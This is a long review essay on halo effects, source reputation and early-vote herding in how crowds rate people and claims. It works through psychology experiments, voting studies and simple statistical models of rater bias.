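Most later research has varied people's looks instead of their warmth, because photographs are easy to swap. Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster published the best-known experiment in 1972. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota each judged photographs of an attractive, an average and an unattractive person. The students expected the attractive people to have more desirable personalities, better jobs and happier marriages, but not to be better parents. In *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, Dion (1990) thought the result had drawn attention partly because most people would deny judging character by a face.

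Eagly and colleagues (1991) combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis and found a moderate effect on average, though it depended heavily on what raters were asked to judge. Attractiveness made the most difference to ratings of social competence, less to ratings of intellectual competence, and almost none to ratings of integrity and concern for others. The integrity result matters for claims because raters most need to judge whether a speaker is honest, but it isn't settled. *Physical Attractiveness Biases Judgments Pertaining to the Moral Domain of Purity* (Klebl, Rhee and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered studies with 1,778 participants in which looks did affect moral judgements.

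The effect also appears outside groups of Western students. Neuroscience News' *‘Beauty Goggles’* describes a study by Carlota Batres and colleagues in which more than 11,000 people from 45 countries rated 120 faces. In all 11 world regions, the faces that scored higher for attractiveness also scored higher for intelligence, responsibility and trustworthiness. Each participant rated only one quality, so the correlation can't have come from people giving the same number to every question. Different raters must have responded in the same way to something in the faces, and averaging doesn't remove an error that raters share. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of the Attractiveness Halo Effect in Men and Women*, which used Brazilian and German observers, also found strong effects overall, but weaker ones for intelligence and prosociality than for health and social competence.

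Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, changed the looks of the same people by applying a beauty filter to photographs of 462 faces. Each of 2,748 participants rated ten images on seven-point scales. None of them saw the same person twice, and the researchers didn't tell them about the filter. The score for each image was the median of at least 25 ratings, so it was already a small crowd judgement. The filter raised average attractiveness from 3.57 to 5.01. The study's regression lines imply these results for the other qualities:

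| Quality | Correlation with attractiveness, original faces | Average before filter | Average after filter | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.57 | 4.25 | 4.71 | 0.46 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.43 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 0.30 |
| Sociability | 0.60 | 3.95 | 4.68 | 0.73 |
| Happiness | 0.51 | 3.47 | 4.22 | 0.75 |

A filter can't make anyone more intelligent, so the rise of about half a point is an effect of the picture. Taking the median of 25 strangers' opinions did not remove it. Rated trustworthiness rose least, which fits the meta-analysis. However, the filter may have changed more than attractiveness, because it also removes wrinkles, which could change how old a person looks.

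Among the filtered faces, a face rated one point more attractive was rated only 0.12 points more intelligent on average, compared with 0.30 among the original faces. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could reduce the halo effect. That may be true when everyone uses one, but if only some people do, they gain an advantage over the rest.

### Why a halo might arise

Thorndike believed that raters cannot keep their general feeling about a person out of their scores for separate qualities. If so, liking someone should improve the ratings of almost anything about them, even an accent, and the Belgian instructor fits this well. *The “beautiful is moral” stereotype may be an illusion* (Dolan, 2025) reports three studies in which attractive people seemed more moral mostly because participants liked them more. Information about people's moral character also changed how attractive their faces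 seemed (He et al., 2021).

A striking quality may instead lead people to expect specific other qualities. People have beliefs about which traits go together, called implicit personality theories, and these would affect only some ratings. Kelley (1950) pointed out that in Asch's experiments, replacing "warm" with "cold" in a list of traits changed much of the impression but did not shift every trait in the same direction. *From Halo to Conditioning and Back Again* (Rougier, De Houwer and colleagues, 2023) cites findings that people judge attractive individuals to be vainer and less likely to be faithful, which general liking would not explain.

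One person's striking quality can also affect how people judge someone else. Rougier and colleagues repeatedly showed participants a face of neutral attractiveness beside a more or less attractive one. The other face's attractiveness affected how participants later judged the neutral person on other qualities, such as social competence. A flattering photograph beside a written statement might similarly affect how people judge the statement, but these experiments tested only faces and food products.

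Some raters may fail to distinguish the qualities. Someone scoring a stranger's "responsibility" and "dependability" on the same page may well give both the same number. In an experiment by Johnson and Vidulich (1956), raters who scored everybody on one trait per day showed less halo than raters who scored one person per day on every trait. Redesigning the form should reduce this confusion, but it would do little about a feeling that raters bring with them. Confusion between questions also can't explain the result in 45 countries, where each rater answered only one question.

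### When good qualities really do go together

None of the correlational evidence shows by itself that raters are biased, because the qualities they rate may really be correlated. A good education can make a politician both better informed and more articulate, and a rater who gives that politician high marks for both is correct. Psychologists call the real correlation between qualities "true halo" and any correlation that raters add "halo error".

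The real correlation between beauty and intelligence seems to be small. Tauchner (2024), in the master's thesis *Beauty and the Genes*, combined studies that used IQ tests on 50,156 people and found a correlation of 0.13, or 0.10 without one outlying study. PsyPost's *Early physical attractiveness predicts a more socially effective personality in adulthood* reports a small link, so the social stereotype also has a little truth to it.

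A rater who knows only a stranger's looks should expect someone one standard deviation more attractive to have an IQ about two points higher (0.13 × 15). If every rater followed this correct rule exactly, their intelligence scores would correlate perfectly with attractiveness. The difference between 0.13 and the 0.57 in Gulati's original photographs therefore isn't necessarily error. Error depends on how far the scores move with attractiveness, and we can't tell from a seven-point scale how many IQ points a rater means by one step.

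When raters have seen how people actually behave, a small model shows how true halo and halo error combine. Suppose that honesty and competence each have a variance of 1 across a group of politicians, and a true correlation of r. A rater's score for each quality is the true value, plus the rater's liking for that politician, plus noise. The liking has a variance of 0.5, has nothing to do with either quality and enters both scores. The noise also has a variance of 0.5 but is separate for each score. The covariance of the two scores is then r + 0.5 and each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is (r + 0.5)/2. Averaging a hundred raters gives different results depending on whether they like the same politicians:

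| True correlation | One rater | 100 raters, same likings | 100 raters, unrelated likings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The single rater is equally biased in every row, but overstates the correlation only when the true figure is below 0.5. At 0.5 the liking and the noise offset each other, so the ratings show the true correlation. Similarly, in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, participants rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely, and exaggerated only the small ones. Someone who looks for halo error by comparing correlations could therefore miss it.

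Averaging cancels noise and unrelated likings, which makes a shared liking easier to see. The same issue arises when crowds score a claim on several qualities at once. Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three journals and found that rating errors were defined and measured inconsistently.

Nisbett and Wilson give a further reason to distrust correlations, using the example of a football player and a drama student who rate other men. The football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while the drama student likes witty men and finds a lean build handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both raters' scores for likeability and looks will correlate, even though neither judgement influenced the other. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning raters to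 one of two versions of the same person. Even a strong link between warmth and good looks in the world cannot explain why the same Belgian's face appealed to one group and irritated the other.

### From people to claims

A rater may find a speaker charming without believing a word of what they say. Landy and Sigall (1974) came closer to the judgement of claims by asking 60 male students to mark an essay. Some students saw a photograph of an attractive woman who had supposedly written it, some saw an unattractive woman, and the rest saw no photograph. The average marks out of nine were:

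| Essay | Attractive author | No photograph | Unattractive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well written | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poorly written | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The students had the whole essay in front of them, so they didn't need to guess its quality from the author's face. Most of the difference in ratings came from students marking down the unattractive author, especially when the essay was poor. If the same happened with claims, a weak argument from an unappealing person would be marked down most. But the experiment was small, and it tested judgements of writing quality rather than truth.

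Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) tested whether the source of an article changes what readers believe, by giving students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for example, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across several topics, a net 23 per cent of readers moved towards the article's position when the source was trustworthy, compared with about 7 per cent when it was not. Both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. People usually vote on a post straight after reading it, when the source has most influence.

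Looks seem to matter less than credibility. In an experiment by Shelly Chaiken (1979), students approached others on campus with a prepared case against serving meat at breakfast and lunch. Attractive speakers persuaded 41 per cent to sign a petition, and unattractive ones 32 per cent. Even this gap may not be due to looks alone, because the attractive speakers also had better grades and communication skills. Experiments that change only the photograph beside a text avoid this problem.

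Prestige doesn't always improve how people judge someone's other qualities. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who expected a lecturer to be warm rated him a more effective teacher than those who expected him to be cold. Whether they thought he was a professor of social psychology or of physical education made no difference.

How much a source matters also depends on how much the audience cares. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had students listen to strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final examination, proposed by either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a high-school class. Students who thought the examination would start the next year, and so affect them, responded mainly to the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to the source. Someone who scrolls past a post about a distant council's budget is probably more like the second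 group. Partisans care a great deal, but they may already like or dislike the politician speaking, and none of these experiments tested the effect of such existing feelings.

### When a reputation is worth using

Believing Oppenheimer rather than *Pravda* about reactors may be reasonable, because a source's track record is evidence about its claims. Suppose a local newspaper has been right about council contracts nine times out of ten, and a gossip site six times out of ten. A reader who knows nothing else about a new claim should give it a 90 per cent chance of being true if it comes from the newspaper and 60 per cent if it comes from the gossip site.

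This reasoning works only if the record concerns the same sort of claim. Prizes in physics are little evidence that the winner is right about who bribed the mayor, and a pleasant voice is not a record. Reputation should also count for less when readers can check the evidence themselves. Readers can judge an essay's quality from its text alone, but they can seldom inspect everything behind a news report.

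What helps one reader may still harm a crowd. Suppose raters score a claim from 0 to 100, and that their own readings of it have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The source's reputation also suggests a score, with an error of 10 points, which is the same for everyone. To minimise their own expected error, each rater should give the reputation a weight of 80 per cent. The expected squared errors are:

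| | One rater | Mean of 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim, reputation ignored | 400 | 4 |
| Ordinary claim, 80% weight on reputation | 80 | 64 |
| Misleading claim, reputation ignored | 625 | 229 |
| Misleading claim, 80% weight on reputation | 89 | 73 |

For the ordinary claim, relying on reputation cuts each rater's error by four fifths but makes the crowd's error 16 times as large, because all hundred raters use the same evidence. The misleading claim shifts every rater's reading by 15 points in the same direction, as a skilfully written false story might. In that case, the crowd is much more accurate when raters rely on reputation than when they don't.

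A platform could hide the source while people rate and then add the source's record to their average once. In this example, the best weight for the record would be about 4 per cent for the ordinary claim and 70 per cent for the misleading one, so the platform would need to know roughly how much the claim had misled readers. Hiding the source doesn't require raters to notice their own bias. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar point about blind review, arguing that we should be suspicious even when honest people say they judged independently. But blinding is limited with social claims, because raters can't judge whether a minister lied about a budget without learning which minister it was.

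## Do crowds that rate several qualities at once show a halo effect, and can a model remove it?

Hiding who made a claim removes one source of halo, but a rater who scores the claim on several qualities can still let a single overall impression affect every score. Ito and Kashima (2024) looked for this effect in paid crowd workers, then tried to correct it statistically. Workers scored 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on five criteria. Depending on the condition, each task covered either a single criterion or all five together.

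Scoring all five criteria together brought their scores closer to each other. The variance across criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for the reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for the profiles, while the average scores barely changed.

The texts were the same in both conditions, so a real correlation between the qualities (true halo) can't explain the fall. If workers had just become kinder or harsher, the averages would have moved. Halo fits better, because a worker who judges by an overall impression scores a text's weak points higher and its strong points lower, which narrows the gaps and leaves the average about where it was. If every score moves a fraction w of the way towards the text's average, the variance is multiplied by (1 − w)². The figures then imply that w was about 0.21 for the reviews and 0.15 for the profiles. A criterion that scored two points below a review's average when rated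 alone would score about 1.6 points below it when rated with the others.

Halo isn't the only possible cause. If different people did the five separate tasks for a text, some would be more lenient than others, which would widen the gaps between the criteria, whereas one person scoring all five would be equally lenient throughout. A standard deviation in leniency of just under half a point would be enough to produce the whole fall for the reviews. Workers in a hurry might also give similar numbers down the page without having formed any impression of the text. Ito and Kashima give conflicting accounts of which condition ran first. The order matters if the same workers could join both, because they would bring practice and perhaps remembered opinions to the second.

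### Adding the impression to a model

The usual way to combine such scores is to average them. Ito and Kashima instead fitted a statistical model of where each score comes from. In a plain additive form, their base model is

xᵢⱼₖ = qᵢ + dᵢₖ + aⱼ + cₖ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here xᵢⱼₖ is the score that rater j gives item i on criterion k. The item's overall quality is qᵢ, and dᵢₖ is how much better or worse the item is on that criterion. The rater's leniency is aⱼ, positive for generous raters. The criterion bias cₖ is how much higher or lower scores on criterion k tend to be for all items, and eᵢⱼₖ is noise with variance σ².

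The extended model adds hᵢⱼ, rater j's overall impression of item i, and a variance τ² common to all the criteria. In the additive form, τ² is the variance of the impressions:

xᵢⱼₖ = qᵢ + dᵢₖ + aⱼ + cₖ + hᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

The impression does not depend on k, so it adds the same amount to all five of the rater's scores for that item. Unlike leniency, it is specific to one rater and one item. A worker who is generally strict may still love a particular review.

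Take a review with an overall quality of 3.0 and a rater with a leniency of 0.3. The other numbers are also invented:

| Criterion | Item's difference, dᵢₖ | Criterion bias, cₖ | Base prediction | Actual score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.2 | 4.1 | 5 | 0.9 |
| B | +0.2 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.1 | 3.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| D | −0.3 | +0.1 | 3.1 | 4 | 0.9 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.2 | 2.6 | 4 | 1.4 |

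The base model has to treat the five leftovers in the last column as independent errors that happen to point in the same direction. The extended model attributes most of their total to one shared impression. With τ² and σ² both at 0.5, the best estimate of that impression is the average leftover, 0.9, multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²/5), or 0.83, which gives 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each leftover leaves noise of 0.15, −0.25, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.65.

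In practice nobody knows the rater's leniency beforehand. Suppose this is the rater's first review and leniency has a variance of 0.25 across raters. The rater's average score is 4.2, which leaves 1.2 points to explain. The base model attributes 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1), or 71 per cent, of this to leniency and would take 0.86 points off the rater's scores for the next review. The extended model attributes 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 29 per cent, to leniency and would take off 0.35. Because it has no impression term, the base model treats five scores from one mood as five independent pieces of evidence that the rater is generous. The mistake shrinks as the rater scores more items, and after ten the base model attributes 96 per cent to leniency and the extended model 81 per cent.

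If every rater scored every item and the additive version treated all raters as equally noisy, it would rank the items by their plain averages with or without h, so the correction couldn't help. An impression term can change the ranking when raters cover different items, or when the model also estimates each rater's reliability.

The additive form doesn't fully describe the experiment's results either. Adding the same h to five scores leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but Ito and Kashima found that the gaps narrowed. Their raters must also have given less weight to the differences between the criteria. That would make the estimates of dᵢₖ too small, and subtracting an impression would not correct this.

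### Ten raters against a hundred

Ito and Kashima tested the models by comparing their estimates from a small number of raters with the mean of 100 separately collected ratings, which they treated as the truth. With ten raters, the rank correlation for overall quality rose from 0.314 under the base model to 0.602 under the extended one for the reviews. For the profiles, it rose from 0.736 to 0.822. The results for single criteria were less stable.

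The gain for the reviews is large, but the number of texts is small. With 50 items, a Spearman rank correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent margin of roughly 0.2 either way. For the 36 profiles, the 95 per cent range around 0.736 runs from about 0.53 to 0.86, which includes 0.822. The two models judged the same texts, so the difference between them is more certain than these ranges suggest. The profiles also had less room for improvement.

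A bigger problem is that the benchmark, the mean of a hundred ratings, is also a crowd judgement and may have a shared bias. People who score only a review's informativeness still read the whole review, and if a lively style leads most of them to overrate it, the benchmark will contain that halo. The test therefore shows that the extended model brings ten raters closer to a larger crowd working under better conditions, which is useful, but it doesn't show that either crowd is right.

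The model has the same limitation. It can correct for differences between raters' impressions of a text, but not for an impression they all share. Suppose every rater's impression of a text is half a point too high. Adding 0.5 to every hᵢⱼ for that text and subtracting 0.5 from its qᵢ leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the scores fit both descriptions equally well. Under the model's usual assumption that impressions average zero, the half point is counted as quality.

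Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had a related problem measuring halo in student essay scores given by people and large language models. Sunkavalli predicted each score from the essay's quality and the marker's severity, then checked whether the prediction errors for the different qualities being marked were correlated. For the same human markers, these correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the AI judges. This is probably because, with only two human markers per essay, the estimate of its quality absorbs much of their shared opinion. Adding eleven AI judges moves the estimate away from that opinion, which then shows up as halo. Sunkavalli concluded that halo figures from different calibrations can't be compared, and that this applies to the study's own preregistered comparison of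 AI and human markers.

### The price of asking separately

Asking about one criterion at a time is simpler than modelling the impression, and could reduce even a shared halo. Ito and Kashima paid $500 to have the reviews rated this way, and $250 to have all the criteria rated together. At those prices, a platform could spend the same money on ten people rating all five criteria together or five people rating each criterion separately.

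Which is better depends on what the platform wants to know. Using the variances from the worked example, and assuming that separate tasks go to different people and remove the impression completely, the expected squared errors are:

| | Ten joint raters | Five separate raters per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, impressions unrelated | 0.085 | 0.03 |
| Single criterion, impressions unrelated | 0.125 | 0.15 |
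| Overall score, shared half-point impression | 0.335 | 0.03 |
| Single criterion, shared half-point impression | 0.375 | 0.15 |

For the overall score, separate tasks are much more accurate, partly because they use 25 people instead of ten. For a single criterion, joint rating is slightly better if the raters' impressions are unrelated, because averaging ten biased ratings leaves less error than averaging five unbiased ones. If the raters share an impression, separate tasks are better. These results assume that separating the tasks removes the whole impression, which is optimistic. If it removed none of an unrelated impression, the error of separate tasks for a single criterion would be 0.25 instead of 0.15.

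An earlier experiment suggests that separation doesn't always pull scores apart. In *RankME* (2018), crowd workers judged 300 computer-written texts, each based on a list of facts. Three workers scored each text for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality, either together or in separate tasks. On six-point scales, the correlations were:

| Pair of qualities | Scored together | Scored separately |
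|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and overall quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Informativeness and overall quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 |

The paper concludes that separate scoring can minimise correlations between criteria, but the correlation in the middle row rose, as it did with the two other rating methods the researchers tried. Separate scoring also changed what workers saw. Those who scored naturalness didn't see the list of facts, while those who scored the other two qualities did. Scores for overall quality may simply have followed the information workers were shown. Separate scoring made workers agree more about overall quality, raising reliability from 0.02 to 0.41, but reliability for informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

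AI graders allow a cleaner comparison because the same grader can score an essay twice without remembering the first attempt. Sunkavalli had six cheap models score five competencies in one request, then in five separate requests. The median correlation between the leftovers fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. About half of the measured halo remained, perhaps because each request still contained the whole essay. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has AI judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid halo. It is unclear whether people would improve as much.

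Separate tasks also let each rater see more items for the same amount of work. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, asked 200 online workers to judge which fifth of a large pool of job applicants each score fell in, without telling them how the scores were distributed. Workers who saw five scores were wrong by 1.14 fifths on average, and those who saw twenty by 0.84. The second group did better on its last five scores than on its first five, even though workers could go back and change earlier answers. But a rater who sees all of an applicant's qualities can skip the rest after one bad result. In the paper's simulations, this saved a lot of work with little loss of accuracy when the qualities were strongly correlated.

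Separation also changes how much damage one prejudiced rater can do. Wang and colleagues analysed an extreme case with two raters, two equally large groups of applicants and two qualities that are always equal in each applicant. One rater is fair, and the other gives zero to everybody in the second group. If each rater takes half the applicants, the best applicant loses unfairly a quarter of the time, by being in the second group and getting the prejudiced rater. If each rater takes one quality for all applicants, everyone in the second group loses half their score, so their best member wins only by being more than twice as good as the best of the first group. Separation is better only if the chance of such a lead is above a quarter. When the prejudice affects just one of the two qualities, however, separation never does worse. A site that splits claims between partisan raters must similarly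 choose between a few badly distorted scores and many slightly distorted ones.

### Scoring summaries, conversations and politicians

Another way to look for halo is to compare a crowd with experts who have scored the same things. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) did this with summaries rated on four criteria. It treated each pair of criteria as if they were two raters and measured their agreement, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average was 0.45 for crowd workers and 0.05 for experts. The gap is partly an artefact, because the experts' average combined positive and negative values that cancelled out. Ignoring the signs, it was 0.27. The measure also falls when one criterion generally gets higher scores than another, so experts who thought most summaries fluent but incomplete would seem to show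 less halo. Even so, both groups judged the same summaries, so true halo (a real correlation between the qualities) can't alone explain why the crowd's scores agreed so much more.

Without such a comparison, high correlations are hard to interpret. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports that when outsiders rated conversations about films, their scores for results, interaction and competence merged into one general signal of quality, which the paper calls a pronounced halo effect. But these qualities may really occur together, since a recommender that understands a request probably also gives more accurate and useful answers. The scores were also averaged over raters, which makes any common element stand out.

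The closest evidence on social claims has the same limitation. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, with ten workers per statement. Workers first rated a statement's overall truthfulness and gave a web page to support their answer. They then rated seven qualities, including whether the statement was neutral, precise and complete, and whether the speaker was trustworthy. For the American statements, average correctness scores correlated at 0.86 with overall truthfulness. On Kendall's tau, a stricter rank measure, the correlation with overall truthfulness was 0.60 for the speaker's trustworthiness, 0.43 for precision and 0.30 for comprehensibility.

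In Soprano and colleagues' study, only 12 per cent of workers gave the same answer to every question, which is evidence against a complete halo. But their conclusion that the qualities capture independent information is too strong, given a correlation of 0.86. The link with trustworthiness is also ambiguous. Workers may have doubted a claim because they disliked the politician, or distrusted the politician because they had just judged the claim false, which would be a reasonable inference. Everyone answered the questions together and rated truthfulness first, so the data can't separate these explanations.

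The timings suggest that workers gave the seven qualities little separate thought. They spent 85 seconds on overall truthfulness, including the search for a web page. Average times for the other qualities rose by about a second with each question on the form, from 3 seconds for correctness to 9.4 for informativeness. These times appear to be cumulative, in which case each answer took about one second. Soprano and colleagues think workers had already considered the other qualities while checking the claim. Workers who quickly based each answer on an overall impression would produce the same timings.

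An experiment with separate tasks could distinguish the two, but it would cost far more than it did for restaurant reviews because each rater would have to research the claim. Eight people answering one question each would need roughly 680 seconds in total, compared with about 95 for one person answering all eight. A platform could avoid most of that extra cost by giving every rater the same evidence to read, but any slant in the evidence would then affect them all.

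## Do early votes change the votes that follow?

The crowd workers in these studies gave their scores separately. People who vote on a public site can usually see the score so far, so the crowd's result can depend on who votes first, even if everybody weighs the evidence perfectly. This first-impression effect differs from a primacy effect, in which one person's judgement depends on which evidence they read first.

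### How two votes can decide a thousand

Suppose a claim about a mayor is equally likely to be true or false, and anyone who looks into it reaches the right conclusion 70 per cent of the time. Readers vote one at a time, can see all the earlier votes and try to vote correctly. The first reader votes according to what they found. If the second reader found the opposite, the evidence is tied, and we can assume they go with their own finding.

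Suppose the first two readers vote "true" and the third finds that the claim is false. Each finding for the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.7/0.3, and each finding against it divides them by the same amount, so the three findings together leave odds of 7 to 3 that it is true. The third reader should therefore vote "true". Later readers can't tell from that vote what the third reader found, so the fourth reader and everyone after should also vote "true", whatever they find themselves. The site eventually shows 1,000 votes to none, but the total reflects what only two people found. Economists call this an information cascade.

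If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third reader is in the same position as the first. The first two readers are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time, so the crowd settles on the wrong answer in 9/(49 + 9), or 15.5 per cent, of cases. Five independent raters deciding by majority would do about as well, with an error rate of 16.3 per cent, and 101 would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. Copying still makes sense for each person, because those who follow the crowd are right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if they relied on their own judgement. But it also lets anyone who secretly casts the first two votes decide the result.

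Real voters don't all follow the crowd. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that even if many people choose the most popular option, others may resist and choose the best one, which can correct an early mistake. Suppose that in the example, where each voter's own finding is right 70 per cent of the time, some voters always back the leading answer and the rest always vote for their own finding. Correct votes will outnumber wrong ones in a mistaken cascade only if more than 71 per cent of voters (0.5/0.7) vote for their own finding. If the claim is easier and people get it right 90 per cent of the time, 56 per cent is enough.

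### One random vote

In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how an early vote affects later votes on a news site that, according to MIT News, works much like Reddit. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments an artificial up-vote, gave others an artificial down-vote and left the rest alone. The artificial up-vote made a further up-vote 32 per cent more likely and raised final scores by 25 per cent on average.

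The down-vote had no lasting effect on average scores. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people followed the negative rating while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out.

The down-vote may still have changed opinions. Both kinds of artificial vote led more people to vote, and because most votes on the site were up-votes, the extra votes could hide a shift towards more negative opinions. Suppose an ordinary comment gets ten votes, 80 per cent of them up, for a score of 6. If a down-vote draws in two more voters and lowers the share of up-votes to 75 per cent, the score is still 6.

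Higher turnout could also explain some of the up-vote's effect. But Taylor reports little sign that the artificial votes attracted different types of people, and the share of up-votes changed within the same groups of users. At least some voters must therefore have changed their opinion.

The effect appeared for the topics of politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics or general news. The sociologist Duncan Watts asked whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to this site.

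### Changing minds or changing the audience

An experiment on Reddit suggests that the pattern does vary between sites. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, used a program to give an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes:

| | Effect of an up-vote on final score | Effect of a down-vote on final score |
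|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik's site | +25% | No clear effect |
| Posts, Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments, Reddit | No clear effect | −37% |

Most Reddit posts finish with a score of 2 or less, so a few very popular items dominate the averages. Rank-based tests, which depend less on those items, did find a difference for up-voted comments, so the average may hide a small effect.

The sites also order their content differently. Muchnik's site listed comments by time, but Reddit moves posts with higher scores up the page, where more people see them. Suppose 100 people vote on a post, 70 up and 30 down, for a score of 40. If an early up-vote brings in 25 more voters who split the same way, the score rises to 50 without anyone changing their mind. Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains most of the effect on posts. In a long discussion, a single down-vote may also push a comment out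 of the 200 that Reddit shows by default, but Glenski and Weninger didn't record where the comments appeared, so they couldn't test this.

A site that judges claims by the share of up-votes would avoid much of the visibility effect, but not the change of opinion that Taylor describes. On Reddit, an up-vote cast an hour after a comment appeared had no significant effect, though a late vote on a post still did make a difference. Only 22 per cent of the 500 subreddits (topic forums) with the most posts showed a significant effect of up-votes, though this is more than chance would produce.

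Voters may not notice any of this. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on their votes. The students who watched the Belgian instructor were similarly unaware that liking him had affected their other ratings.

Visible comments can have a different effect from visible votes. In a 2026 field experiment described by Columbia Business School, Donati and Song showed posts by a racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users. The posts had opposing comments, supportive comments, both or none. Opposing comments led to more reactions, comments and clicks, while supportive ones made little difference. In a separate online experiment with 5,000 participants, opposing comments gave people a worse opinion of the organisation. A site that ranks posts by engagement could therefore promote a post because of comments that make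 readers think less of its author.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Researchers can measure the average effect of one vote by adding an artificial one. To find out how much the outcome depends on who arrives first, they need to repeat the process from the start several times with different people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website where 14,341 people could listen to and download 48 unknown songs.

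Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. The songs and the kind of people were the same in each, so large differences between worlds had to come from chance and its effect on later visitors.

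Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. They also made success harder to predict, as the same song could do well in one group of listeners and poorly in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among people who couldn't see the counts.

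The experiment had two versions. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in a random order on a grid, with the counts beside them. In the second, the songs were in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second version, probably because of the ranking, although the change from a grid to a column may have contributed.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed some of them a popularity chart turned upside down. According to *Leading the Herd Astray*, most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. An information cascade with no independent voters would prevent this kind of self-correction.

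Choosing a song to download is a matter of taste, unlike judging whether a minister lied. People may also follow a chart because they enjoy listening to the same music as others, which would be a poor reason to believe a claim.

### Anchoring and copying in the same task

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, tested both kinds of first-impression effect by asking paid workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Under ordinary conditions, the workers agreed with experts about 80 per cent of the time.

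Eickhoff tested anchoring (relying too much on the first information received) by first asking workers to guess the answer from a document's age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index". Their guesses were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. After seeing the document and having the chance to change their answers, they were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for workers who saw everything at once. We would expect this result if workers kept their first guess in about 44 per cent of cases and otherwise judged normally (0.44 × 49 + 0.56 × 81 ≈ 67). Workers who saw the document before the useless facts did as well as those who saw everything together.

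To test whether workers copy earlier votes, Eickhoff gave them made-up counts of how many of ten previous workers had called a document relevant. The higher the count, the more likely workers were to call the document relevant too, though counts between four and six had little effect. Showing the real votes did less harm than showing made-up ones, but it still reduced accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent, apparently because workers followed early mistakes.

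In a larger test with 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, accuracy was 79 per cent under ordinary conditions, 69 per cent with visible votes and 63 per cent with the useless first stage. Visible votes lowered accuracy by between 1 and 22 percentage points across the nine sets of documents, so the average is a poor guide to their effect on political claims.

Anchoring did more harm than copying in this test, but copying could do more harm in a large crowd. Arbitrary first guesses differ from worker to worker, so a majority can outvote many of the mistakes they cause. If three workers judge independently and each is right 67 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 75 per cent of the time. Workers who copy each other tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote is less likely to correct.

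### When other people's answers help

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked whether people improve their answers if they see what others think. They put 144 students into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate answers to six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had recorded in 2006. The students answered alone, then revised their estimates four times. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing.

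Seeing other estimates brought the students' answers closer together without significantly improving the group's accuracy. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored a group 6 if the truth lay between the two middle estimates of the twelve, and 0 if it lay outside the range. Seeing other estimates lowered this score by about one point. It also made the students more confident.

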